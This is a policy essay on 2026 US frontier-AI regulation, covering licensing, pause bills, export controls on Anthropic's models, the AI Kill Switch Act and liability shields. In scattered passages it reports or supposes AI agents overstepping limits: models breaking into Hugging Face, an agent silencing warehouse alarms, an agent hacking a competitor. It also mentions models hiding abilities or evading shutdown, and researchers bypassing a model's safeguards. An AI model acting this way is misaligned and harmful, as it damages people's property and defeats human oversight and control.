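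That is a good reason to give officials precise tests and short deadlines. It is a weaker argument that licensing must stop development, because a lab could still produce three generations a year under a deployment license with a two-month review. The charge of a disguised ban fits PauseAI's condition much better, although PauseAI makes little effort to hide its aim. Castro also argues that foreign developers would continue their work and that anyone could download their open-weight models. If so, an American license would move development abroad more than it would pause it.

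Castro prefers voluntary testing by a federal center, and he notes that the major developers have generally not objected to giving the government access for this. But they may be willing because the center can't refuse them permission.

Some people who want a pause fear the opposite, that a license would make the race respectable. A company with an approved model could tell its investors and critics that the government had judged the model safe enough, and its rivals would hurry to get approval for theirs. Senator Sanders made a related point when he introduced his bill in September, saying that when racing toward a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal". PauseAI's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, say that humanity should not build superintelligent systems "until or unless we know how to keep ...".

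Even if each licensed model carries little risk, the total risk can build up. Suppose officials license any model with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and three companies each release three models a year that only just pass. Over ten years they would release 90 models. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 8.6%, although every model had met the standard. Officials could avoid this by limiting the total risk from all developers, but then they might reject a company's application because its rivals had applied first.

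### A halt ordered by Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would order a pause directly. The pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

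This pause could be shorter than one caused by a licensing standard that no developer could meet. If the department hired its staff and published its rules within 18 months, the pause would end then, even if no one had learned to control the systems. Under PauseAI's condition, training would stay on hold until someone had. However, opponents in Congress who wanted development to continue could prolong the Act's pause by refusing to fund the department.

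The permanent part of the bill would probably matter more. In their September 3 summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. When they introduced the bill three weeks later, news reports described superintelligence as systems that exceed human performance. A model that is as good as people at most tasks but no better would fit the first definition but not the second.

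The bill would also ban any system with one or more "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason, the first of the six is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include the capacity to deceive people and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess or fund such a system, or deploy it internally or externally. The ban would therefore cover systems that are built but never deployed, which a deployment license would not.

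The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw models that frontier labs already have. If that reading is right, the pause would in effect never end for those labs, because a charter would be useless to a company whose models all had a forbidden trait. Penalties run to 20 years in prison in some cases, and the criminal provisions cover reckless as well as deliberate violations. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI. A court might read the precursor clause more narrowly than Reason does, but it would have to do so despite the sponsors' description of current models.

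In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill, though he accepts much of its reasoning. He supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but he rejects a permanent ban by one country. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among the bill's supporters, and considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

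In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He thinks it might win some Republican votes. The bill could leave out the charters and the new department, but someone would still have to decide how much of a lab's research its models could legally do.

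## What US control of model releases did in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government kept two companies' new models from the public for two to three weeks, although Congress had passed no licensing law. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and White House officials asked OpenAI to hold back its next model.

### The Mythos warning and the June 2 order

Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself. In April, it announced its Mythos model and warned that the model was too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely. It shared Mythos only with invited organizations, for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing. By June, about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

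The Trump administration had opposed this kind of oversight. On its first day, it rescinded a requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). After the Mythos announcement, it brought back government testing in voluntary form through the executive order of June 2.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run power grids. The 30 days needn't delay public release. If a developer planned to give a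 model to banks on April 1 and to everyone on May 1, officials could test it in March without changing the May date.

The clause disclaiming mandatory licensing means only that this section of the order does not authorize licensing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict Anthropic's models ten days later without violating the order's wording, though companies had good reason to feel misled.

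The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out weaknesses in the voluntary scheme. A major developer could decline to take part, officials could define the covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find a danger. The order also relied on existing budgets.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

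Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone, including Americans.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

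Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the discovery, reporting that older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when the company tested them. If so, the order took away nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass, so outsiders have no official account to compare with the company's.

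Anthropic also warned that if officials treated every company the same way, recalling models over one narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments". No developer knows how to prevent every bypass, so this would have amounted to a pause on releases. Officials eventually accepted safeguards that were far from perfect. Anthropic trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

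On June 26, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again on July 1. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for its research. Some of this extended existing work, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse because officials had just taken its main product off the market.

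### OpenAI's limited preview

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to around 20 companies on June 26 (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026).

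OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the preview a short-term step and said such a process should not become the "long-term default". The Commerce Department's AI testing center then examined the model, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a full launch (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

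### Days of delay and the pace of development

| Model | Original release | Government action | Who had access meanwhile | Wider access | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Public, June 9 | Export controls, June 12 | No customers | July 1 | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Selected partners, June 9 | Export controls, June 12 | No customers | June 26, for some American organizations | 14 days for those organizations |
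| GPT-5.6 | Public launch planned for June 26 | Request for a limited preview | About 20 approved companies | July 9 | 13 days |

The figure for GPT-5.6 depends on Altman's public statement that OpenAI had planned an open launch on June 26. OpenAI's announcement also cited the company's uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so the company might have limited the launch anyway.

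Neither measure restricted training, but the June 12 order did affect work inside Anthropic, because its foreign employees lost access to the models. A deployment license that did not cover in-house use would not have had that effect. How much research the order disrupted depends on how many of Anthropic's researchers are foreign nationals, which Anthropic did not disclose in either of its statements. OpenAI's employees could still use GPT-5.6.

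OpenAI's version numbers give a rough idea of the pace of releases. The company went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, six steps in 46 weeks, or about one every eight weeks. By late September, less than 12 weeks after the public launch of GPT-5.6, it had a GPT-6.1 ready to consider for release. Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, so this doesn't prove that development sped up, but it shows no sign of a slowdown. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before is also evidence against a slowdown.

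OpenAI itself then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the company's own researchers had raised security concerns. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). OpenAI had also paused training twice that summer, so a slower autumn at the company would have been weak evidence about the effect of the government's controls.

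These delays are a poor guide to how long a licensing office would take. Officials were dealing with only two companies, so they could give each unusual attention. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with the Commerce Secretary in person, which would be impossible with dozens of developers applying. Fable 5 was also already on sale, so customers complained about losing it, whereas an unreleased model has no customers to complain. Officials also had no fixed standard to apply. A law with PauseAI's condition might have kept all three models off the market permanently, while a law that required only testing might not have delayed any of them.

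The GPT-5.6 case suggests that officials can test a frontier model's hacking ability in about two weeks if the developer helps. If a 13-day review delayed each training run, a lab with a four-month cycle would produce about 2.7 generations a year instead of three. Tests for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, could take longer.

### The unpublished framework

After GPT-5.6 came out, the government reportedly kept control over early access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed official approval for the partners in their early-access programs. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

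The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official asked about the secrecy said the government did not have to "broadcast" everything unclassified (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

A second *Scoop* (2026), published by Axios on August 4, describes parts of the framework, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models and disclaims any restriction on them after their release. A rule like this would not have covered Kimi K2.7 if its developer had published the weights, even though Anthropic found that the model could identify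 the flaws that led to the June order.

During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who used it and limits on employees' access. Axios does not specify whose employees these are. If the limits apply to the developer's staff, they would interrupt in-house use for up to a month. But officials encouraged companies to submit models close to public release, so engineers could have been using a model for months before the review began.

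Companies outside the August meetings did not know the thresholds or which partners would get early access (Fortune (2026)). A start-up therefore could not tell whether the government would want to review its next model. In September, a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan (2026)). The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would let companies share covered models with foreign governments.

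### Whether this was licensing

Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which argues that no single step created a license but that the steps together worked like one, because officials decided what standard a model had to meet, who got it early and when the public could have it. He gives little weight to OpenAI's consent, since the company had just seen the government take Anthropic's models off the market.

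Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, reached the same conclusion. When the president signed the order, Ball argued that it really set up involuntary preapproval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he says the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved him right. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, calls the result a "backdoor licensing regime".

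After the reported clearance of GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. A week earlier, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written that his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (GovConWire).

The denial is accurate about OpenAI in a narrow legal sense, because officials made a request that the company could have refused. It is inaccurate about Anthropic, which could not bring its models back until the government relaxed a binding order. Even so, the order worked more like a product recall than a license, since Fable 5 had gone on sale without anyone's permission.

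The timing supports Conner's claim that OpenAI gave in to an implied threat, but it can't show what OpenAI would have done without one. The June order fits less well with his account of a government that punishes companies for defying its requests, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch and still received the order. A formal license would at least have given Anthropic a decision it could rely on.

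### Which objections a statute would answer

The lack of legal authority is the easiest problem for Congress to fix. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully impose a permit system by itself. The Commerce Department relied on export law, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

An essay for the Harvard Law Review argues that those rules fit the case poorly. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but a foreign customer of Fable 5 has only potential access to answers the model has not yet produced. The department's own export bureau has said that potential access is not enough. Officials could have tried listing the model as a controlled item instead, but the category for model weights came from a Biden-era rule that the administration had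 rescinded in May 2025. Congress could avoid these difficulties by passing a licensing law.

A statute could also let companies appeal. The June 2 order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court, and in 2018 Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Anthropic might still have raised a constitutional claim, but it chose to comply and negotiate. OpenAI had no order to challenge because it had agreed to a request. Under a licensing law, it would have received a refusal or a set of conditions that it could challenge in court.

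Appeals take time, though, whereas Anthropic's private talks took less than three weeks. If a court needed six months to decide whether officials had wrongly blocked a model, the developer might have replaced the model before winning the case.

Secrecy is harder to remove. Congress would have to publish the law, including who must apply and how long officials have to answer. But it could still let officials classify the tests, as the June 2 order does, which would leave applicants unsure exactly what would make them fail. There are reasons to classify them, since a published hacking test could teach attackers something, and a developer could train its model to do well on it.

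Political favoritism could also survive in a statutory system. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the two failed to agree on limits to military use of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* therefore said it was hard to tell whether the June order came from fear of the model or dislike of the company. Officials restricted OpenAI two weeks later and then restored Anthropic's access, which gives some support to fear of the model as the explanation. But nobody outside the government can compare the two decisions, because no published standard governed either.

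Conner gives the example of a president who lets the Republican Party use a powerful new model before an election but not the Democrats, or who holds up a company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. Such favoritism would be harder to hide under a law that set exact tests and required written reasons than under one that scored an applicant's reputation, like the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill.

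Anthropic objected to the order but not to licensing itself. In its June 12 statement, it complained that the order was neither transparent nor based on technical facts, but said that the government should have statutory power to block unsafe releases. Conner likewise wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision.

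### The AI Kill Switch Act and the pause groups

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would give the government legal power to stop a model after its release. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The response would have to match the severity of the incident. Developers would have to report incidents, preserve the evidence and keep the technical ability to obey an order.

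Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill applies to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Possible triggers include a model that hides its abilities or evades a shutdown order, a loss of control, and conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. These death and damage thresholds are a tenth of those in the ARCH Act, which makes sense for a power meant to stop an accident before it becomes a catastrophe.

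The sponsors present the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face break-in and the awkward use of export law against Anthropic. It suits the break-in better, because none of the triggers that Politico lists clearly covers the problem with Fable 5, a bypass of the model's safeguards that had harmed nobody.

The power would also have limits in an accident. In the warehouse case, losses would have passed $100 million over the holiday weekend, but the agent had silenced the alarms, so officials would probably have learned of the damage too late. The developer could not have obeyed a shutdown order in any case, because the start-up was running its own copy of an open-weight model. If courts strictly interpret the duty to keep a working off switch, that duty might prevent large developers from publishing the weights of their strongest models.

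A rich company might also be tempted to delay complying unless a court order or angry customers forced it to. Fines would run up to $20 million a day, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $90 million a day, so a company of its size could lose more by complying than by paying the fines.

Two of the groups that want superintelligence prohibited welcomed the bill. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Connor Leahy of ControlAI calls it a step in the right direction but adds that more work is needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute supports it as a matter of national security. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, also backs it, but because he expects it to let American AI "accelerate". He compares the switch to a car's brakes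 and argues that customers will trust systems that someone can stop.

The bill's text is compatible with both hopes, since it would let a developer train and release any model without permission as long as the developer kept the means to turn it off. That is much weaker than PauseAI's demand for proof of safety before training. Like the AI LEAD Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it first.

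## Trading safety rules for protection from lawsuits

A government that adopts both licensing and liability has to decide whether a licensed developer that passed every audit must pay for the harm if it still causes a disaster. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would make the developer pay, while an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would usually have exempted it.

### How much protection compliance can buy

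Suppose a developer runs every test the law requires, but criminals still use its model to shut down a hospital chain, which loses $2 billion. If compliance gives no protection, the tests don't change what the developer owes. Under the ARCH Act, it would owe the full $2 billion, and the chain could still bring any other claim existing law allowed.

A legislature could instead treat compliance as evidence of care, as American courts usually do in negligence cases. A jury hears about the tests but may decide that a careful company would have done more. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 took this approach. A court would have considered the quality of a developer's safety plan and how faithfully the developer had followed it, without treating either as decisive.

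More generous protection subjects developers that comply to a lighter liability rule. Aguirre's safe harbors, for example, replace strict liability with negligence. A legislature could go further and require the hospitals to prove recklessness, meaning that the developer knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Full immunity would leave the hospitals with no claim.

American law gives drug makers and medical device makers different protection from lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but the Supreme Court let her keep her damages because Congress had not meant approval to replace state lawsuits. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court had ruled against a patient whose catheter burst during a heart procedure. The device law bars states from adding their own requirements,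 so FDA approval blocked his claims. An AI licensing law that didn't mention lawsuits would probably leave developers open to them, as the drug company was.

Device makers' protection from lawsuits depends on how closely the FDA reviewed the device. It covers devices that went through full approval, which took the FDA about 1,200 hours per application by the Supreme Court's account. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court refused to extend it to a device that had gone through a lighter review, which took about 20 hours on average.

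### Certificates for careful developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. People could still sue them under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

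A certified developer would owe the hospitals nothing, because criminals had misused its model. But if the model had shut down the network by mistake while installing updates for a hospital administrator, the hospitals could still sue. In less clear cases, such as when a customer asked an agent to find a competitor's prices and the agent broke into the competitor's computers, a court would have to decide whether the customer had misused the model or the model had malfunctioned.

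Ball would regulate companies rather than individual models. He points out that developers update their models almost weekly, and that thresholds based on a model's characteristics missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Overseeing the company could also cover models it uses only in-house.

Several certifiers would compete on cost and methods. This could produce better tests, but it could also let developers choose the most lenient certifier. If a certifier had five clients of equal size, failing one could cost it a fifth of its revenue. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against certifiers competing on leniency. He also thinks certifiers could pass safety information between rival developers, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

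### The Illinois shield

Illinois SB 3444 would have protected developers from more kinds of claims and required less of them. Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it in April. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes the endorsement as a shift for OpenAI, which had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

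The shield in the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. It covered "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct that a model engaged in without meaningful human intervention and that would have been a crime if a person had done it.

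A developer that had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would not be liable if it had:

- published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model
- published a report at the time of release that summarized its risk assessments

The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. The developer had to disclose "whether and how" it would use outside testers, so it could comply by saying it would not use any. The bill did not require any official to read the protocol.

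A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models, though the bill didn't require the models to do well on the tests. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework also counted, so the documents California already required might have been enough. A developer didn't need to publish anything new for a model if it reasonably expected the model's risk not to differ materially from that of one it had already evaluated.

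The shield applied only to catastrophic harm. Suppose a developer was careless but not reckless, its model caused 99 deaths, and courts awarded $5 million for each. The developer would owe $495 million. If the model caused 100 deaths in a way the shield covered, the developer would owe nothing. The ARCH Act also has a threshold of 100 deaths, but it makes developers strictly liable when that threshold is reached.

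To get the bill's liability shield in the warehouse case, the developer would have had to argue that its own model had done something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as deliberately ruining other people's goods. If the judge agreed, the owners of the goods could still sue the start-up and the warehouse company, neither of which the bill protected, but the start-up couldn't pay much of the loss.

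The exception for recklessness would have kept some pressure on developers. If managers knew that a safeguard had failed in half of its tests and released the model anyway, a jury could find them reckless. But a company that ran fewer tests would have fewer bad results that could be used to show recklessness. The protocol was supposed to prevent companies from testing too little, but each developer wrote its own.

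The bill never reached a recorded vote. The Illinois General Assembly's official log, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline three times and then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Illinois instead enacted its audit law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). That law requires yearly audits from 2028 but gives injured people no right to sue over violations, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency will enforce it.

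### What survived in California and New York

SB 1047 went further than anything a state has since enacted, though it included neither licensing nor strict liability. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid critical harm, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would have decided for themselves whether a risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general could have sued them over that decision.

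The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Amendments in August 2024 removed a proposed state office for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges for false safety statements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. He objected that it applied to the largest models even when people used them for low-risk tasks, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

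A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the earlier bill's published safety plans, incident reports to the state and whistleblower protections but dropped the duty of care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. SB 1047 would have allowed fines for a first violation of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $50 million for a model trained with $500 million of computing. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

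The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that removed the prohibition and made the law similar to California's.

Reporting rules are easier to pass because nobody has to decide which models are safe enough. They create no new liability for harm, but they may strengthen ordinary negligence claims. If a developer publishes a plan to test its models for hacking ability and then skips the tests, the hospitals can show the jury the plan. They would have less evidence against a developer that published nothing.

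### Preemption and the FRONTIER Act

Developers would rather follow one federal law than several state ones. A federal law could give them this through preemption, which displaces state law on the same matter. Without such a law, presidential pressure on states has had limited effect. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but that Illinois and others were pressing ahead six months later.

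In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. In July, the two lawmakers followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which covers fewer subjects but preempts state laws with no end date.

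The House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits and reporting incidents. A developer might argue that this cancels California's existing reporting law, since states may not "adopt or enforce" such rules. California could answer that its law dates from 2025, so the obligations it imposes aren't new.

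The preemption would stop states from meeting the pause movement's demand for licensing, because the clause on audits covers any requirement to get approval before training or releasing a model. States could probably still impose strict liability, the movement's other demand, because a duty to pay for harm is not a duty to disclose, undergo an audit or report. The bill also preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, such as ordinary negligence. That exception wouldn't cover the ARCH Act, which targets AI developers, but a state could probably still pass it.

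The bill gives developers no immunity, but it gives licensed auditors almost complete immunity when a catastrophe occurs. The only exception is for willful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which victims must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The hospitals could therefore recover none of their $2 billion in financial losses from an auditor that had carelessly approved the developer's safeguards. An auditor that was licensed at the time of the assessment would keep its immunity even if officials later revoked the license for bad work.

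Because this immunity covers only catastrophes, an auditor might face negligence claims over an accident that killed 40 people but not over one that killed 400. Some protection is practical because few auditing firms could survive a lawsuit over a catastrophe, and many might otherwise refuse the work. But this immunity leaves the possible loss of a license as the main penalty for carelessness.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, objects that preemption would begin immediately, while the market for auditors would take years to develop. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, states could lose their powers that day. Large developers would have until March 2028 to publish safety frameworks and arrange yearly compliance audits. If officials licensed the first suitable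 auditor that month, the largest developers wouldn't need the more demanding assessments until March 2029. However, developers would have to publish a report with each new model from the start.

ARI also fears that the preemption could reach laws that protect patients and consumers. The wording gives this some support, because the clause on incident reports covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and isn't limited to catastrophes or frontier models. A company that makes software for reading X-rays could argue that a state may no longer require it to report missed tumors. ARI's other complaints are that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and lets developers decide whether to release a dangerous model.

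An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but it could not block a release itself. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or in-house use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. This would make it harder to repeat the June order against Anthropic, although officials could try to give a different reason.

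Some safety advocates supported the revised bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption and strong auditing rules in statements collected by Capitol Releases. Others prefer to let states keep experimenting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as laboratories trying a variety of approaches, though the states disagree about key definitions.

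The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Democrats are set to control both chambers in January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard could follow.

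### What each side gains and gives up

Protection from lawsuits gives companies certainty. A developer that knows which tests will satisfy the law can budget for them, and its investors don't have to worry that a jury will later demand something else. The developer also has less reason to make its models refuse harmless requests, which is one of Ramakrishnan's worries about heavy liability.

The public could also gain if protection persuades developers to accept rules they would otherwise avoid. If certification reduced the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 0.5%, the expected harm would fall by $150 million. But if the accident still happened, the victims would get nothing from the developer, so a fair trade would need another source of compensation.

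The main drawback is that a protected developer has little reason to do more than the law requires. For example, a developer might meet every legal requirement and still have a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, which it could afford to pay for. Another $60 million of testing would halve that chance and reduce the expected harm by $100 million, so the testing is worth doing. In this example, a jury would find the developer careless after an accident 40% of the time if it had stopped at the legal minimum and 10% of the time if it had done the extra testing. The jury would find it reckless 5% of the time at the legal minimum and never after the extra testing.

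| Effect of compliance | Expected payment at the legal minimum | Expected payment with extra testing | Does the developer do the testing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection from strict liability | $200 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Evidence of care in a negligence case | $80 million | $10 million | Yes |
| Liable only for recklessness | $10 million | $0 | No |
| Full immunity | $0 | $0 | No |

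A regulator could solve the problem by requiring the extra testing, but it would first have to know the test existed. The developer is more likely to know, but immunity removes its financial reason to act on that knowledge. SB 3444's liability shield started at $1 billion in damage, so it would have blocked many claims that a large developer could pay in full.

Protection can also outlast the reasons for it. From 1996, Michigan shielded drug companies from most lawsuits over FDA-approved medicines. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims across the country. Patients in Michigan generally couldn't sue, and the state didn't repeal the shield until 2023. Congress originally planned for the cap on nuclear liability to expire after ten years, but has extended it repeatedly, most recently to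 2065.

AI rules are likely to become outdated faster than rules for drugs or reactors, because a test that suits this year's models may miss what next year's can do. SB 3444 would have ended once there were overlapping federal rules, but not if its own requirements proved too weak. A legislature could instead make protection expire every two years unless lawmakers voted to renew it, and limit it to dangers for which the developer had passed an independent test. A developer that had passed only a hacking test would then remain liable if its model helped someone make a biological weapon.

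## Whether licensing protects the largest companies

Critics of licensing say it would protect incumbents, the companies already at the frontier when a rule takes effect. Meeting the rules could take a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of an incumbent's. Officials might also trust applicants they already know more than newcomers, and incumbents might help write the rules. Those rules could shut out open-weight models, which are often the cheapest alternative to the incumbents' products. A law could avoid one of these problems and still have the others.

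### Compliance costs

If a developer had to spend $20 million on tests, audits, security and lawyers to get a model licensed, that would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. A developer that expected a $300 million profit from the larger run before licensing would still go ahead. One that expected $15 million from the smaller run would not, which would leave the first developer with one fewer rival.

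How much the $20 million matters depends on which models need a license. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4, about $490 million for 5 × 10^26 operations, work out at roughly $1 for every 10^18 operations. At that price:

| Operations in training | Cost of training | $20 million as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $10 million | 200% |
| 10^26 | $100 million | 20% |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | $490 million | 4% |
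| 10^27 | $1 billion | 2% |

A license starting at 10^25 operations, as ControlAI proposes, would triple the cost of the smallest models it covered. The same expense would be minor for a company trying to match the leaders.

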